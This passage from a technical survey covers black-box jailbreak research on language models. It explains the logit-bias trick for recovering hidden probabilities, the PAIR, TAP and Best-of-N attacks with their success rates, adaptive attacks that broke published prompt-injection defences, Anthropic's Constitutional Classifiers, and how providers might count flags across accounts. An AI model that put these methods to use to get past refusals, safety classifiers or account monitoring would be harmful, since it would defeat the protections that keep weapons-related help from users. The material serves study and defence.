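The perfect scores depend somewhat on the judge. On ten models, GPT-4 judged every attack successful, while a test based on fixed phrases gave success rates of 90% to 98% and the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 gave 86% to 98%. For a weaker attack on Llama-2-Chat-7B, the success rate was 76% with GPT-4 as judge and only 16% with the phrase test. On Claude 2.1, GPT-4 sometimes gave the maximum score to replies that only copied the template's empty outline.

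With a reused suffix, the search on Llama-3-Instruct-8B took fewer than 200 iterations for most requests and 4,000 for fewer than a tenth. These counts leave out the queries that produced the first suffix and the work of writing the template. All the closed models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates don't describe the models in use in late 2026.

### Which probabilities providers return

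In early 2024, according to Sitawarin and colleagues, Cohere returned log-probabilities for all possible tokens, OpenAI's chat interface returned them for only the five most likely, and Anthropic returned none. One of Google's PaLM-2 interfaces returned them for every token of a text the user supplied, so an attacker could measure the probability of a response's whole opening with one query.

OpenAI changed what attackers could learn three times in about half a year:

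| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Stopped returning log-probabilities for tokens in the prompt |
| December 2023 | Began returning log-probabilities for its chat models' likeliest next tokens |
| March 2024 | Stopped users' adjustments from affecting the reported log-probabilities |

The last change closed a way around the short list. OpenAI let users add a bias b to a token's logit, for instance to discourage an unwanted word. An attacker could use this to lift a hidden token into the top five and then correct for the bias. If p is the true probability and q the reported one,

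p/(1 − p) = e^(−b) · q/(1 − q).

Suppose "Blue" has a probability of 0.1%, too low to appear among the probabilities the model returns. An attacker can apply a bias that multiplies its odds by 1,000, which raises the probability to about 50%, then divide the resulting odds by 1,000 to recover the original 0.1%. An attacker of an image classifier in the partial-information setting cannot bias the scores this way.

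Andriushchenko and colleagues thought that attacks relying on the bias no longer worked after the change. In May 2024, Hayase and colleagues thought that such attacks were still possible but would cost much more. An attacker could raise the bias until the model wrote the token, using binary search to find the smallest value that worked. Random search did not need the bias. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens, and the template was often enough to put the desired token among them.

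Removing log-probabilities altogether would stop these searches, but Sitawarin and colleagues note that it would make the service less useful to honest customers and wouldn't stop attacks that use only the text. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers could also get a usable score from the training loss reported by fine-tuning interfaces, which let customers train a hosted model further.

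These accounts describe interfaces between 2023 and early 2025. OpenAI alone changed its rules three times within months, so anyone testing a model in late 2026 has to check which probabilities its interface returns.

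## 2023 to 2026: attacks on language models that return only text

Without log-probabilities, an attacker sees only the text of each reply. In the earlier example of the assistant that must never name a colour, suppose one wording of a question about the sky makes it comply once in 1,000 tries and another makes it comply once in 100. An attacker who sends each wording 50 times gets only refusals from both 58% of the time. Random search over tokens stalls here because the attacker can't tell which changes to keep.

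On images, the Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting from a picture that the classifier already gives the desired label. Of the best-known text attacks of 2023 and 2024, PAIR and TAP instead use a second language model to interpret each refusal and revise the request, while Best-of-N ignores the refusals and sends many random variations of the request.

### PAIR

A reply in words can contain more information than a class label. "I can't discuss colours" is a plain refusal, while "It looks much like the sea today" comes close to an answer. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), an attack called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) makes use of such differences:

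1. An attacker model, itself a language model, writes a prompt meant to produce the forbidden reply.
2. The target answers the prompt without any record of earlier attempts.
3. A judge, usually a third model, decides whether the reply counts as a success.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what went wrong, and revises the prompt.

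The researchers ran 30 separate conversations for each request, with up to three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries. On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4% against Llama-2 and at most 3% against two Claude models.

Successful attacks in this test took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna, 23.7 on GPT-4 and 33 on GPT-3.5, so the "twenty queries" of the title is too low for the two GPT models. These averages leave out failed attacks. If every failed attack on GPT-4 used all 90 queries, the average was about 121 queries per success. That is still far fewer than the 256,000 evaluations in a full GCG run, although GCG makes those on a model the attacker controls.

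The choice of judge affects all these rates. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three people on 100 replies. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority most often, on 88% of replies, but it counted 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. Llama Guard counted only 7% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks but missed 47% of the real ones. The researchers chose Llama Guard to be conservative, so PAIR's true success rates may be higher than the published ones.

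Revising the prompt seems to matter less than the description of PAIR suggests. Most successes came on the first or second attempt in a conversation, and in very long conversations the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Removing the written assessment lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 87%, but the two published results for the complete method (93% and 88%) differ by about as much. Much of PAIR's success may therefore come from making many varied first attempts.

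PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, which helps them get past filters that reject improbable text. One such filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%.

Chao and colleagues say that social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information, inspired PAIR. The method did not derive from image attacks. Their appendix mentions Ilyas and colleagues' attack on Google Cloud Vision and the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack on object detectors, but describes this literature as "designed for a separate setting". The two fields do share researchers, and a 2025 thesis on robustness, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes PAIR as a chapter.

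### TAP

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's conversations into a branching search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes four revisions of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards those that no longer match the original request, without querying the target. The attack sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator rates each reply from 1 to 10. If none receives a 10, the attack keeps the ten prompts with the highest ratings and starts another round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

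An attacker can use the ratings to rank failed prompts, much as a score-based attack on an image classifier uses the margin to rank failed inputs. The ratings are much cruder, because two plain refusals both receive the lowest rating even if one prompt was far closer to success.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two attacks on 50 requests, using Vicuna as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge. The query counts include failed attacks.

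| Target | Success rate: PAIR | TAP | Mean queries: PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 4% | 60.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 76% | 37.7 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 90% | 39.6 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 84% | 47.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 94% | 40.3 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 60% | 55.0 | 116.2 |

TAP succeeded more often and used fewer queries on all the GPT models. On Claude 3 Opus it also succeeded more often but used twice as many queries, so part of its advantage there may come from a longer search.

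TAP's two additions to PAIR, branching and a check for off-topic prompts, both helped. On GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate fell from 84% to 48% without branching. Without the check, it fell to 72% and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4, since off-topic prompts can fill the ten places and push out useful ones. A safety classifier made little difference on some targets. When Llama Guard checked GPT-4's replies, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, compared with 90% without Llama Guard.

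TAP's practice of keeping the ten best candidates resembles the genetic searches used against PDF detectors and text classifiers. However, Mehrotra and colleagues built TAP on PAIR and compared it to Tree of Thoughts, which helps language models solve problems by exploring several lines of reasoning. They don't present TAP as a descendant of image attacks.

### Best-of-N

The attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) needs no attacker model. It makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request, sends the result, and has GPT-4o judge whether the reply is harmful. It repeats this until it gets a harmful reply or the budget of N samples runs out, each time making fresh changes to the original request without using the results of earlier attempts.

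With 10,000 samples per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of 159 requests against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues read every reply the judge flagged, which matters because even a small error rate produces mistakes over 10,000 replies. They counted partial answers that contained relevant information as successes.

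Some of this success comes from randomness in the model's replies, but more comes from the changes to the request. With 500 samples, the altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the unaltered request on the three models compared. The successful prompts were also unreliable, producing a harmful reply only about 30% of the time when sent again.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate, A, roughly followed a power law,

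−log A = a · N^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model. For example, if the success rate is 50% after 100 samples and b is 0.3, the formula predicts 71% after 1,000 and 84% after 10,000. Forecasts from the first 1,000 samples missed the final success rate by an average of 4.6 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law.

A slow rise of this kind doesn't require the attack to learn anything. If half of the requests succeed with a probability of 10% per sample and the other half with 0.1%, the overall success rate is 33% after 10 samples, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. Nearly all of the easy requests succeed within the first 100 samples, so the later gains come from the hard ones.

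Best-of-N also works with other kinds of input. It succeeded on 56% of harmful requests when GPT-4o received them as text in a picture, with random fonts, sizes and backgrounds. The request is plainly visible in these pictures, so they are not adversarial examples with small perturbations. The closest image attack is the random noise that Hosseini and colleagues used on Google Cloud Vision. But Hughes and colleagues relate their results to research on repeated sampling from language models, and contrast their method with Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, which needs log-probabilities.

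Best-of-N is simple, so it is easy to combine with other methods. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, placing a long series of example conversations before the request succeeded only 6.3% of the time when used alone. Combined with Best-of-N, it reached a 74% success rate in 274 samples, while Best-of-N alone needed about 6,000. All the models targeted with PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N date from 2024 or earlier, as do those in the tests with log-probabilities.

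### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most successful attacks on language models as the same four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores the results, selects the best candidates and updates the method for proposing new ones. In GCG, gradients guide the proposals and the loss is the score. In PAIR, the attacker model proposes the prompts and the growing conversation serves as the update. Best-of-N has no real update because its proposals never change in response to the replies.

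The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used this loop to test 12 published defences. Two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model processes for a user, such as a web page or an email. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work:

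- a search in which a language model rewrites the best candidates so far
- reinforcement learning, which trains the attacker model itself on the scores of its earlier attempts
- GCG, for one defence only
- a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes

| Type of defence | Defences | Success rate of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
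| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, including 2% for MetaSecAlign. The MetaSecAlign evaluation used a fixed set of known attacks, which is weak evidence of how a defence performs against an attacker who changes tactics after each failure. The same problem had misled developers of image defences. The first attacks on PixelDefend, for example, were too weak to break it.

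The results don't show what an attacker could achieve from text alone, because some of the automated attacks also used the detectors' confidence scores or the probability of a chosen reply. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so the paper is weak evidence about how much computing power an attack needs.

On a selected group of tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. Hundreds of people working together are a stronger opponent than one program, so this doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search.

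Automated attacks can also exploit their own scoring. When Nasr and colleagues let the attacker model choose the word that StruQ's target should output, the attacker learned to repeat that word many times, as Hayase and colleagues' starting prompts had done. This raised the score but revealed nothing about the defence, so Nasr's team checked all the successful attacks by hand.

### Constitutional Classifiers

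The detectors in that test were mostly small models. Anthropic trained larger ones for the narrower purpose of blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the main model's reply as it is generated. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. An attacker needs a single prompt that gets past the input classifier, the main model's own refusals and the output classifier.

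Anthropic tested a version of the system in public and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours on the task and held more than 300,000 chats over seven days. Four participants obtained answers to all eight test questions, but only one did so with a fully universal jailbreak. Finding a universal jailbreak is harder than succeeding in most jailbreak tests, where a single harmful reply is enough.

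*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original system added 23% to the computing needed and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The original output classifier judged each reply without the question, so attackers could have the model disguise an answer to look harmless on its own. The successor system fixes this weakness by judging the reply together with the question.

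In tests by human attackers, the original design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the new classifier had 2 in 226,000. The new classifier's failure rate was about half as high, but the failure counts are small. At the original rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four failures, and chance alone would give two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

To save computation, the final system first screens every exchange with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the main model's internal activations. Only exchanges the probe flags as suspicious go to a second stage, which combines the probe with a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that this uses 40 times less computation than checking everything with their first version of the new classifier. That version used about 50% more computation than the original pair, so the final system uses about 27 times less than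 the original pair.

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic instead of 0.38%. Over 1,700 hours of testing, no participant found a jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort. All the researchers worked at Anthropic, so these results still need independent confirmation.

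In February 2026, Davies and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported that an automated decision-based attack had succeeded against two deployed classifiers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The attack used only whether a classifier had flagged each exchange, and it took hundreds of thousands of queries.

### Monitoring accounts

An attack of that length is hard to hide from a provider that counts flags. Even if a classifier flagged only 1% of 500,000 queries, the attacker would collect 5,000 flags. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring many exchanges together, as well as judging each one separately. Unlike stateful detection of image attacks, counting flags works even if the queries have nothing in common. Flagged queries are again worse for the attacker than unflagged ones.

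There is little public information about how providers do this. Davies and colleagues used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they expect that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. This suggests that providers already act on repeated flags, but it doesn't show how many flags lead to a ban or over what period.

A low threshold for banning accounts would harm legitimate users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges at random, someone who has 1,000 such exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one flag, so banning people after a single flag would be unacceptable. If the provider waited for five flags, it would wrongly ban about 170 of every million such users, and the attacker with 5,000 flags would need about 1,000 accounts.

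In practice, some users are wrongly flagged more often than others. A virologist or a chemistry teacher may ask many harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones, and could collect five flags in an afternoon. A provider can reduce this harm by having people review accounts before closing them, but the reviewers then have to read private conversations. Linking accounts that belong to the same person would make it harder for attackers to spread their queries across several accounts, but would reduce privacy further.

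Monitoring also works better against some attacks than others. Best-of-N can send thousands of oddly spelled versions of one request, which gives a provider many chances to detect it. PAIR and TAP often finish within a few dozen queries, and the main model's refusals count as flags only if the provider records them that way. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can use it from new accounts with no flags, so the provider still has to find the jailbreak and retrain its classifiers to block it.
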